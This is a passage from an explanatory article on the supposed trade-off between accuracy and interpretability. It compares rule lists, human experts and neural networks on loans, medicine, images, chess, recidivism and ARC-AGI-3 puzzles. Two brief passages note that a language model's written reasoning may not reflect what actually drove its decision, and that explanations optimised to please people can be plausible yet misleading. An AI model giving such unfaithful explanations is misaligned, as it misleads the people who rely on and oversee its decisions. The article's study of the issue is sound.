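# The accuracy-interpretability trade-off: neural networks, rule-based systems and humans compared

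## What does the trade-off picture claim?

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the idea, widespread in machine learning and statistics, that the most accurate methods of making decisions are also the hardest to understand. It is usually applied to computer models, with large neural networks described as accurate but opaque and short sets of rules as easy to read but weak on hard tasks. A looser version places humans between the two, because an experienced person is thought to judge better than a checklist and explain her decisions better than a network. If the idea is right, hospitals, courts and banks that want decisions they can understand have to accept more wrong ones.

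### One loan application, three decision-makers

Suppose a bank uses a rule-based system to decide on loan applications. Such a system is a program that applies explicit if-then rules, whether experts wrote them or an algorithm learned them from past loans. This one has ten lines, which it checks in order, stopping at the first whose condition the applicant meets. Line one refuses anyone who has defaulted in the past year, line two refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45 per cent of income, and line ten approves everyone who is left. The entire reason for a refusal is the line where the program stopped, together with the earlier lines that did not apply. A refused applicant can read those lines, check whether the bank had her income right, and work out what would have to change. For example, paying off some debt would get her past line two, though line six might still stop her.

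A loan officer reads the same file, perhaps talks to the applicant, and refuses the loan. When asked why, he says that her income looked unsteady. This answer is useful because she can understand and dispute it, and he can give more detail if she asks. But nobody can inspect his thinking to confirm that he refused because of her income rather than her postcode or manner.

The bank's third option is a neural network, a model that computes its output using many learned numerical weights, none of them labelled with a meaning. The network multiplies the figures in the file by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces a single number, such as a 31 per cent chance of default. The bank refuses anyone above 25 per cent, so it rejects this applicant. In one sense the bank can account for this decision perfectly,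 since it can print every weight and every multiplication, but the printout is no use to the applicant and little use to the bank's own engineers. To give a shorter explanation, someone has to add a further procedure to the network.

Accuracy is how often a decision-maker is right on new cases, or another stated measure of how well it does the task. Interpretability is how well a person can tell from the decision-maker's own workings how it reaches its decisions. An interpretable model is one whose form is itself the explanation, such as the ten-line list, a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or a points score.

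An explanation is a statement, usually in words, of why a decision came out as it did, and it may or may not match the process behind the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 publications, cites a definition under which an explanation should be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other, so they need separate names. A faithful explanation names the factors that in fact drove the decision. Philosophers and computer scientists also call this fidelity, which *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) takes to mean that the explanation reflects how and what the model computes. A legible explanation is one a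 person, or a weaker model, can follow and check. The printout of the network's arithmetic is faithful but illegible. The officer's remark about unsteady income is legible, but we don't know whether it is faithful. The line of the rule list is both faithful and legible. Legibility also depends on the reader, which is why the survey's own definition includes the audience. A credit analyst may understand an explanation that an applicant does not.

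Language models, the neural networks that produce text, blur the division between the officer and the network. Many of them write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the loan file, such a model might write three paragraphs weighing income against debt and then recommend refusal. The applicant can read those paragraphs as easily as she can listen to the officer. But the same unlabelled weights produce both the paragraphs and the recommendation, and the postcode could have been the deciding factor even if the model wrote about debt.

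### Reading the mechanism and asking for reasons

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretable" has at least two meanings, and that people who call a model interpretable seldom specify which they mean. One is transparency, which means that someone understands how the model works. The other is post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, where the model or an added tool gives useful information about a decision but may not show how the model reached it. Post hoc explanations include verbal explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, simple approximations that hold only near one case, and similar past cases. A loan officer who justifies a refusal by citing an earlier borrower with the same profile is giving an explanation of this last kind.

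Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, as they can with the ten-line list. The next, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, even if the whole model is too big to hold in mind. A large decision tree can meet this standard because each branching point corresponds to a plain sentence about the applicant. A model with obscure inputs does not meet it, and even a weight that looks meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model,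 which adds up weighted inputs, provably settles on a unique solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks (those with many layers).

Lipton points out that size can cancel the advantage of a readable form, so an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The loan rules are easy to follow because there are only ten. A system with four thousand would still be rule-based, but no applicant could follow it. Lipton also observes that humans show none of the three forms of transparency. To the extent that people are interpretable at all, it is through the explanations they give afterwards, and the process that produces those explanations may be distinct from the one that produces the decision. How well people know their own reasons is an empirical question with its own literature.

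Lenders choose models on these grounds. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's figures into a probability. Lipton notes that the company's technical report cites interpretability as a motivation. The inputs include the average age of accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. As a side effect of readability, borrowers who know which inputs count can work on them, whatever the model's form. For instance, they can request regular increases in their credit lines, which lowers their debt ratio while their spending stays the same.

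### Where the picture comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave an early and very direct statement of the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He began with two aims of data analysis. Prediction means saying what the output will be for future inputs, and information means learning something about how nature connects the inputs to the outputs. Most statisticians, 98 per cent by his estimate, pursued both aims by assuming a simple equation for the process and fitting it to the data. A minority treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well.

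Breiman graded two such algorithms. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a large tree of court delays to an assembly of Colorado judges, and overheard one say he had known all along which district was dragging its feet. A random forest, which grows a hundred or so randomised trees and lets them vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets in his comparison, but the margins varied widely. The error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on a data set for recognising letters, and from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on one about diabetes. The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model therefore ranged from large to almost nothing, depending on the task, even in the paper that named the conflict between simplicity and accuracy.

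Breiman then said that the choice between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong question. Analysts want reliable information, and a readable model is only one way to get it. His example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4 per cent of held-out patients and the forest 12.3 per cent. Two variables stood out in the regression's coefficients, the part a doctor would read, but on their own they gave an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than the 20.6 per cent from predicting that everybody survives. Breiman scrambled the forest's inputs one variable at a time to see which mattered, and found two different variables, either of which alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. The data set is small and he advocated forests, so the example is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it shows that someone can read a model easily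 and learn something false about the world from it.

This answer suits a medical researcher better than the loan applicant, who wants to know why this model refused her, not what makes borrowers default in general. A faithful account of the model tells her that, even if the model is mediocre.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, turned the picture into a chart in 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation to prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described a programme to make machine learning more understandable. One slide places the names of learning techniques, including neural nets, random forests, Bayesian belief nets and decision trees, on a chart with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial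 Intelligence Program*, explained what the chart was meant to show: the highest-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, the least accurate.

The slide marks the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph. The graph plots no measurements and specifies no task, data set or unit of explainability. Each technique's position reflects somebody's general impression. The graph includes neither humans nor rule lists, and the closest thing to a rule list is the decision tree. The version with people in the middle seems to have no standard source, and is best treated as a common-sense addition to the chart.

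The slide was meant to motivate spending on DARPA's goal of moving the frontier, the set of best available combinations of accuracy and interpretability, where gaining more of one means losing some of the other. Gunning listed three ways to do this: alter deep networks so that they learn explainable features, build better models of the structured, readable kind, or infer an approximate readable model from the behaviour of an opaque one. The programme planned to evaluate explainability by testing users rather than by examining the models. It would ask, among other things, whether an explanation satisfied users, whether it helped them predict what the system would do, and whether they performed their own task better with it.

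Five years later, the programme's managers and evaluator, who drew the chart, modestly revised their view. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that the programme had assumed an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and that this fitted the research results of the time. During the work, however, they found evidence that explainability can improve performance. Their intuitive explanation was that training a system to produce explanations gives it additional supervision, which pushes it towards better internal representations of the world. They added that this may not hold in every case and that much work remained to find out when it does.

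The chart is still used despite these doubts. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) places rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end, with modest accuracy on complex tasks, and deep networks at the accurate end. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves sets of rules to explain a neural network, calls the inverse relationship between accuracy and interpretability a common observation in the literature and presents its results as a challenge to it.

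### Four claims in one picture

With people added, the picture contains four claims which could be true or false independently of each other:

1. Neural networks are the most accurate of the three decision-makers.
2. Rule-based systems are the most interpretable.
3. Humans fall between the two, on accuracy and on interpretability.
4. Suitable training can narrow the gap, giving a network's accuracy together with an explanation people can use.

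None of them says that the trade-off is unavoidable. Crook and colleagues state the strict version in a reply to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks belief in the trade-off is largely unwarranted. In this version, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. A single task would be enough to satisfy "some", but "necessarily" is hard to establish because a readable model that performs worse today might perform better after another year of work. The DARPA chart covers machine learning in general but makes a weaker claim about necessity. Its heading, "Learning Techniques (today)", limits it to current methods, and there would have been little reason to fund eleven teams to overcome the trade-off if it were unavoidable.

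Whether the claim about accuracy is true depends on the task, as Breiman's letters and diabetes data already suggest. On the claim about rules, Crook and colleagues give three reasons why one model is easier to understand than another: it is smaller, it represents things in units people recognise, and its inputs affect the output separately instead of through complex interactions. A short rule list does well on all three, but only the recognisable units have much to do with its being made of rules.

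The fourth claim concerns explanation training, which rewards a model for giving legible or faithful explanations. Learning to give legible explanations may reduce a model's accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. The DARPA retrospective's remark about extra supervision raises the possibility that this training sometimes improves accuracy instead. Lipton warned that someone who optimises explanations to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with an algorithm that produces plausible but misleading ones. Such an algorithm would appear more interpretable on a chart whose horizontal axis measured only how well people liked the explanations.

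The claim about humans has a more basic problem, because the horizontal axis means different things for different decision-makers. The rule list is placed on it because anyone can read the rules directly, and the loan officer because he can say why he refused. If the axis measures transparency, he belongs at the far opaque end, probably beyond the network, because the bank can at least rerun the network on the same file with a different postcode to see whether the output changes, but it cannot have the officer decide again with no memory of his first decision. If the axis measures how readily one gets an understandable reason, he may well rank above the rule list, which contains no answer for an applicant who asks why the limit is 45 per cent, and a language model with a chain of thought would sit next to him. He lands in the middle only if one averages the two scales, and nobody has specified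 how to weight them.

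## Which is most accurate on which tasks?

The accuracy axis of the DARPA chart is easier to test than the explainability axis, because researchers can count errors without first agreeing on what an explanation is. But they have to measure accuracy one task at a time, while the chart gives each technique a single accuracy level for all tasks, even though the ranking of rules, people and networks varies by task. Hand-written rules helped a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they never came close to people at recognising photographs. At predicting which defendants will reoffend, a formula with two inputs does about as well as a crowd of people or a commercial risk score.

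### How experts' rules get into a program

The classic rule-based system is the expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. A programmer, called a knowledge engineer, interviews a specialist, writes her answers as if-then rules, runs the program on old cases and shows her the mistakes. She points out what the program missed, the engineer adds or changes a rule, and they repeat the test. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to a new case.

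MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for severe infections, had several hundred such rules. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal, checked their conditions, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. If two rules with strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN gave the conclusion a strength of a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 made 0.82. The doctor could ask why a fact was needed, and MYCIN would print the rule it was working on.

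MYCIN was also good at choosing treatments. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists graded treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten patients is a small sample, and no hospital took MYCIN into routine use. Still, the result counts against the idea that rules are weak on hard tasks in general. Treating meningitis is hard, but MYCIN received each case as a list of named facts, after a laboratory had done its work.

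The difficulty was getting the rules from experts. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, popularised the term "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" for this problem. Interviews are slow, and on many tasks experts cannot state the rules at all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had explained why in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that people know more than they can tell. His example was that we can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A woman asked how she recognises her sister may mention a narrow nose, but many strangers have one too.

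Rules that experts can state tend to accumulate exceptions. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' computer orders had compatible parts, a task with clear facts and right answers. XCON was a commercial success, but Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had some 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Engineers had to check each change against the existing rules.

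Language is harder to write rules for, because the exceptions depend on everything else people know. In an example the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave in 1972, the city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. "They" means the councillors, but if we replace "feared" with "advocated", it means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. A rule-writer would need to describe what councils and demonstrators usually want, and do something similar for every other pair of nouns. Networks that learned from large amounts of text can interpret such sentences without anyone writing these rules. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023), several of them had exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on a standard collection of these sentences by 2019. The language models of 2026 are far stronger.

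### Photographs

Rules for recognising a cat in a photograph are hard to write because the program receives only pixel values. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. No single number is enough to identify a cat, and moving the cat slightly to the left changes thousands of them, so a rule about the pixel at row 40, column 112 is useless.

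Before 2012, researchers got round this by writing formulas to measure features such as the direction of the edges in each patch of an image, then training a fairly simple classifier on the results. This hybrid was the closest competitive approach to a rule-based system. The main contest, ImageNet, had 1,000 categories and allowed a program five guesses for each image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their network got 15.3 per cent of images wrong, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reduced the error to 3.57 per cent.

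The usual figure for the human error rate, 5.1 per cent, comes from one man who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2015). A second person, who had practised on only 100, missed 12 per cent of a smaller sample. About 37 per cent of the first man's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and in another 24 per cent he had not realised that the right category existed. The network's "superhuman" score therefore partly reflected his weaker knowledge of dog breeds and of the list of categories.

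Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five trained people and labels that allowed for several correct answers. Only the newest networks equalled the best person. On the 590 categories of everyday objects, people were 4 percentage points ahead of the best network, and 10 points ahead on a newly collected set of images. People did equally well on the old and new images, while every network did worse on the new ones. These results are also dated, and they don't show how a 2026 network would do against the same five people. But hand-designed features have not come back into use, and networks and people were always close on this task, with rules far behind both.

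### Chess

Chess is a hard task on which rule-based systems did win. A classical chess program has a search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores each position where the search stops. The program picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays the best moves for their side. A hand-written evaluation mostly works by adding points for advantages such as an extra pawn or a rook on an open file, and subtracting points for weaknesses such as an exposed king.

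Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, took this approach to an extreme. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), the machine's chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, and it searched between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Chess players could state much of what they knew, as they did in books on open files and exposed kings, and the search made up for much of what they couldn't. Deep Fritz, a later program with a hand-written evaluation, beat the then world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 in 2006. For about two decades, then, rule-based programs were the strongest chess players, followed by people.

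Deep Blue was still hard to understand. Anyone could in principle look up one of its patterns and the value assigned to it, but a move depended on billions of sums of these values. Kasparov found one of its moves in the second game so human that he suspected a person had intervened, and he demanded the logs. As with the four-thousand-line loan system, the rules were explicit, but there were too many for anyone to follow.

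Neural networks then replaced hand-written evaluation in chess engines. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, with no human knowledge beyond the rules. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading engine, which still used a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its judgement of each position must have been much better. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small network trained on positions scored by their older engine, and by early 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation.

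As of 2026, the strongest chess engines still combine a network's evaluation with an explicit search. A network can also play well without search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one that reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. However, it learned from Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions, and it was weaker than Stockfish.

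### Forecasts about people

A doctor predicting a relapse, a university choosing students and a judge deciding on bail all have useful facts about the person on file, but the outcome depends partly on events nobody can foresee. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas on such problems since the 1950s.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 of these comparisons from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. "Mechanical" prediction means any procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs, such as a points score, a table or a regression formula. On average it was about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. Depending on how the researchers counted, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties. The experts' experience made no consistent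 difference, but the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas' advantage hardly depended on statistical tuning. An improper model is a weighted sum whose weights are not the statistically best ones. In the simplest kind, someone puts the inputs on a common scale, decides whether each counts for or against, and adds them up with equal weights. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's judgements of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that the students later received from the faculty, where 1 would be perfect. An equal-weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the same ratings. Both figures probably understate how well one could rank all the applicants, because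 they cover only students whom the university had admitted.

Dawes still saw a use for experts, since people chose the inputs and knew which way each one pointed, while the formula only added them up. People are bad at combining the facts the same way every time, because an impressive reference or a bad morning changes how much weight they give each one. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research in 1954, also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, which the formula has no input for. Judging by Grove and colleagues' figures, experts probably either meet few such cases or think they see one when there is none.

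The best-known test of a commercial system concerns COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions covered age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Participants were correct 62.1 per cent of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who read each description was correct 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was 66.8 per cent accurate, and a more flexible, non-linear model did no better.

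However, the online participants had some help, because the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got a similar result under the same conditions. People did worse than the algorithms when they got no feedback, as in court, and also when both had richer information. The human figure is therefore closer to a best case for untrained people than to an estimate of judges' accuracy.

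The people and models in these studies all seem to reach about the same limit on accuracy, and arithmetic shows why there has to be a limit. Suppose 65 per cent of defendants with a given record reoffend. The most accurate prediction from that record alone is that all of them will, which is right 65 per cent of the time. If p is the share who reoffend among people with the same record, no method can be more accurate than the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over all defendants. A better model can get closer to this limit but cannot pass it without new information.

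None of these studies included a current AI system, so their scores are dated, but the limit does not depend on how good the software is. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The 160 teams had thousands of facts about each family in a study, yet the best entries barely beat a formula with four inputs. A later section compares interpretable and opaque models on such tables in general. Richer records can raise the limit. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a network on detailed work and health histories from Denmark's national registers, and it predicted early deaths clearly better than the existing models they tested. Banks and courts seldom have such detailed records on the people they make decisions about.

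### Unfamiliar puzzles

For most of 2026, people who thought humans still had an edge in accuracy could cite the computer games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) as evidence. It introduced 135 games, each played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells with a few keys or clicks. Players get no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would have to work out each game by trying things.

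The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent for that level, and a model that never finishes the level scores zero. Later levels count for more. A low score can mean that a model failed to finish levels or that it used many more actions than a human to finish them.

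The Foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people on a panel of about ten finished each game on their own. The designers revised or dropped the games that failed this test, so the figure had to be 100 per cent. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each. The published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games used for official scores are harder.

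Programs with hand-written strategies did surprisingly well at first. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 2020, the winner of a contest on an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. For the interactive games, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program with no training. It divides the screen into objects, tries the actions that look most promising, and maps every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. Then it takes the shortest route to an untried action. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across six preview games, which put it third on the private leaderboard and well ahead of the best language models of the time. This result counts levels solved on early games, so it can't be compared with the scores below.

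When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best network, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Later scores were higher, but they depend partly on the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what information is kept between moves. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

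ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. The article also corrected a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were preserved reasoning and condensed history. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's runs have since confirmed that memory matters a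 great deal.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person remembers what she was thinking one move ago, but the Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. In either case, humans have lost their lead or are losing it. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels.

The best models since then have scored about as high. ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, 100.00 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 per cent. The harness is not listed, but GPT-6's score of 99.95 per cent matches Astra's Provider Adapter score, so the new figures should not be read as gains on 62.7. Not all recent neural networks do well. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 2.55 per cent and Inception's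 Mercury 3 Preview 0.17 per cent, both from October or November.

ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each new game as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. In a sense, the network that overtook people at these puzzles was writing a small rule-based system for each one, a job that knowledge engineers in the 1980s had to do by interviewing experts. The written rules may not fully account for its moves.

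### What decides the order

Two features of a task explain most of these results. The first is how noisy the outcome is, meaning how much it varies between cases that look identical on file. Noise limits how accurate any method can be, so the best methods have a smaller advantage, and it makes people's judgments worse when they react to details that don't matter. The second is whether the inputs are already meaningful. When a laboratory, a credit bureau or a court clerk has reduced the case to a few relevant facts, much of the hard work is already done. If the input is pixels, the method has to find the relevant facts itself, which networks and people can do but hand-written rules can't.

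Chess fits this pattern less neatly. It has no noise and its inputs are meaningful, since a program is given the exact position of every piece. Rule-based programs beat human experts using what the experts could describe about good positions, but those descriptions were too incomplete for the programs to keep up with neural networks.

| Task | Order of accuracy | Noise in the outcome | Do meaningful inputs already exist? |
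|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | Networks and trained people close together (last careful comparison 2020); hand-designed features far behind | Low | No, only pixels |
| Chess | Search with a network's evaluation, then search with a hand-written one, then people | None | Yes for the pieces, partly for the quality of a position |
| Forecasts about people | Simple formulas level with or ahead of experts; more complex models add little on ordinary records | High | Yes, in the file |
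| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | The best networks ahead of the median successful person with the Provider Adapter harness; Astra at 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness; explicit search tested only on preview games | Low | No, the player must discover the objects, the rules and the goal |

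## When must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The comparisons between rules, people and networks can't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy, because the methods also differed in their data, their age and the effort behind them. A cleaner test holds everything else fixed. Suppose the bank from the loan example uses the same past loans and the same training method, but now requires the final model to be interpretable. Must its decisions get worse?

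### Choosing from fewer models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, answered this with standard learning theory. They assumed only that somebody, say the bank's compliance office, can judge whether any model that training might produce is interpretable, and they left interpretability itself undefined. Let M be the set of all these models and S the subset that the office accepts. Training normally picks the model in M that makes the fewest errors on the past loans, but if the bank requires an interpretable model, it must pick from S.

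The best model in S can't beat the best model in M, because M contains everything in S. If R(h) is the error rate of model h on new applicants, then

min R(h) over M ≤ min R(h) over S.

This would prove the trade-off if training always found the best model. But training uses a limited number of past loans, and some of those borrowers defaulted for reasons that won't recur. The learned model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, which more data can't reduce. Estimation error is the extra error that results when training on limited data picks a different model. Enlarging the set can't raise the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error, because a larger set contains more models that happen to fit the accidents of the past.

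In an invented example, the bank's best model has an error of 8 per cent and its best interpretable model has an error of 10 per cent. In the table, estimation error is assumed to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of loans, so four times as many loans halve it.

| Past loans | Choosing from all models | Choosing from interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 + 6 = 14% | 10 + 2 = 12% |
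| 4,000 | 8 + 3 = 11% | 10 + 1 = 11% |
| 100,000 | 8 + 0.6 = 8.6% | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2% |

The policy raises a small bank's accuracy by 2 points and lowers a large bank's by 1.6. In general, the policy lowers accuracy only if it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error. Here it always raises approximation error by 2 points, but it lowers estimation error by 4 points for the small bank and only 0.4 for the large one.

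The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set of models is. A standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a model to fit every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "refuse anyone whose debt ratio exceeds t" have a VC dimension of 1. A single applicant can be refused or approved by changing t, but if two applicants have different ratios, no value of t refuses the one with the lower ratio and approves the other. If the VC dimension is d and there are m past cases, then very probably every model in the set has an error on new cases within about √(d/m) of its error on the past cases. Estimation error is at most twice that, because the past cases can make the chosen model's error seem too low by this amount and the best model's error seem too high by the same amount.

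Dziugaite and colleagues used these results to explain why some researchers find a trade-off and others don't. When there is far more data than the larger set of models needs, estimation error hardly matters, and requiring an interpretable model lowers accuracy by the gap in approximation error, which may be large or zero. With a moderate amount of data, the requirement can improve accuracy by preventing the training method from fitting chance patterns in the data.

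The larger set can keep its advantage on moderate data if its best model makes almost no errors, because the bound on its estimation error can then shrink like d/m instead of √(d/m). Ignoring constants, suppose there are m = 10,000 cases, a full set with d = 100 and an interpretable subset with d = 25. If the full set contains a nearly perfect model and the subset doesn't, the bounds are 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, for the full set and √(25/10,000), or 5 per cent, for the subset. The full set then has both the lower achievable error and the tighter bound. This can happen only on tasks with little noise, such as recognising photographs, where neural networks did become far more accurate than models using hand-designed features.

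These are worst-case bounds, and a particular model can do much better. Large networks are flexible enough to fit random answers, yet they often do well on new cases, so the bank can't tell from a network's size how many loans it will need to train it. The bank has to test both kinds of model on loans left out of training.

The argument also assumes the data are fixed, but a readable model can help people improve them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments on it helped her team find faults in the data and redefine the problem. She credits interpretability with making the work more accurate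 overall. This is one project described by an advocate of interpretable models, though the same could plausibly happen wherever experts know things about the records that the modellers don't.

### Readable models that are hard to find

A readable model that is as accurate as any other may exist but take too long to find. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook. Suppose a perfect loan rule approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists, where each condition is a yes-or-no fact or its opposite. The rule is easy to read, but computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can reliably learn a rule in this form in time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of facts, unless RP = NP, a widely disbelieved conjecture about computation, is true.

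The problem becomes easy if the rule doesn't have to be written as three lists. Anyone who satisfies one whole list also satisfies every requirement of the type "at least one of u, v and w", where u comes from list A, v from B and w from C. Someone who fails all three lists breaks at least one such requirement. So the rule is equivalent to a long series of these requirements. With 20 facts and their 20 opposites, there are 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible triples. A program can start with all of them and delete each one that some approved applicant in the data fails. It finishes quickly, but it may need more examples, and the resulting rule could contain thousands of requirements.

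The policy makes the search harder here but doesn't increase approximation error, since the three lists belong to S. This has mattered in practice for decision trees, which Breiman gave a B for prediction. Rudin objects that he was grading CART, his own algorithm from 1984, which picks one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. CART may have missed a better tree. She reports that current programs find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, so they don't contradict her.

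### The price of interpretability

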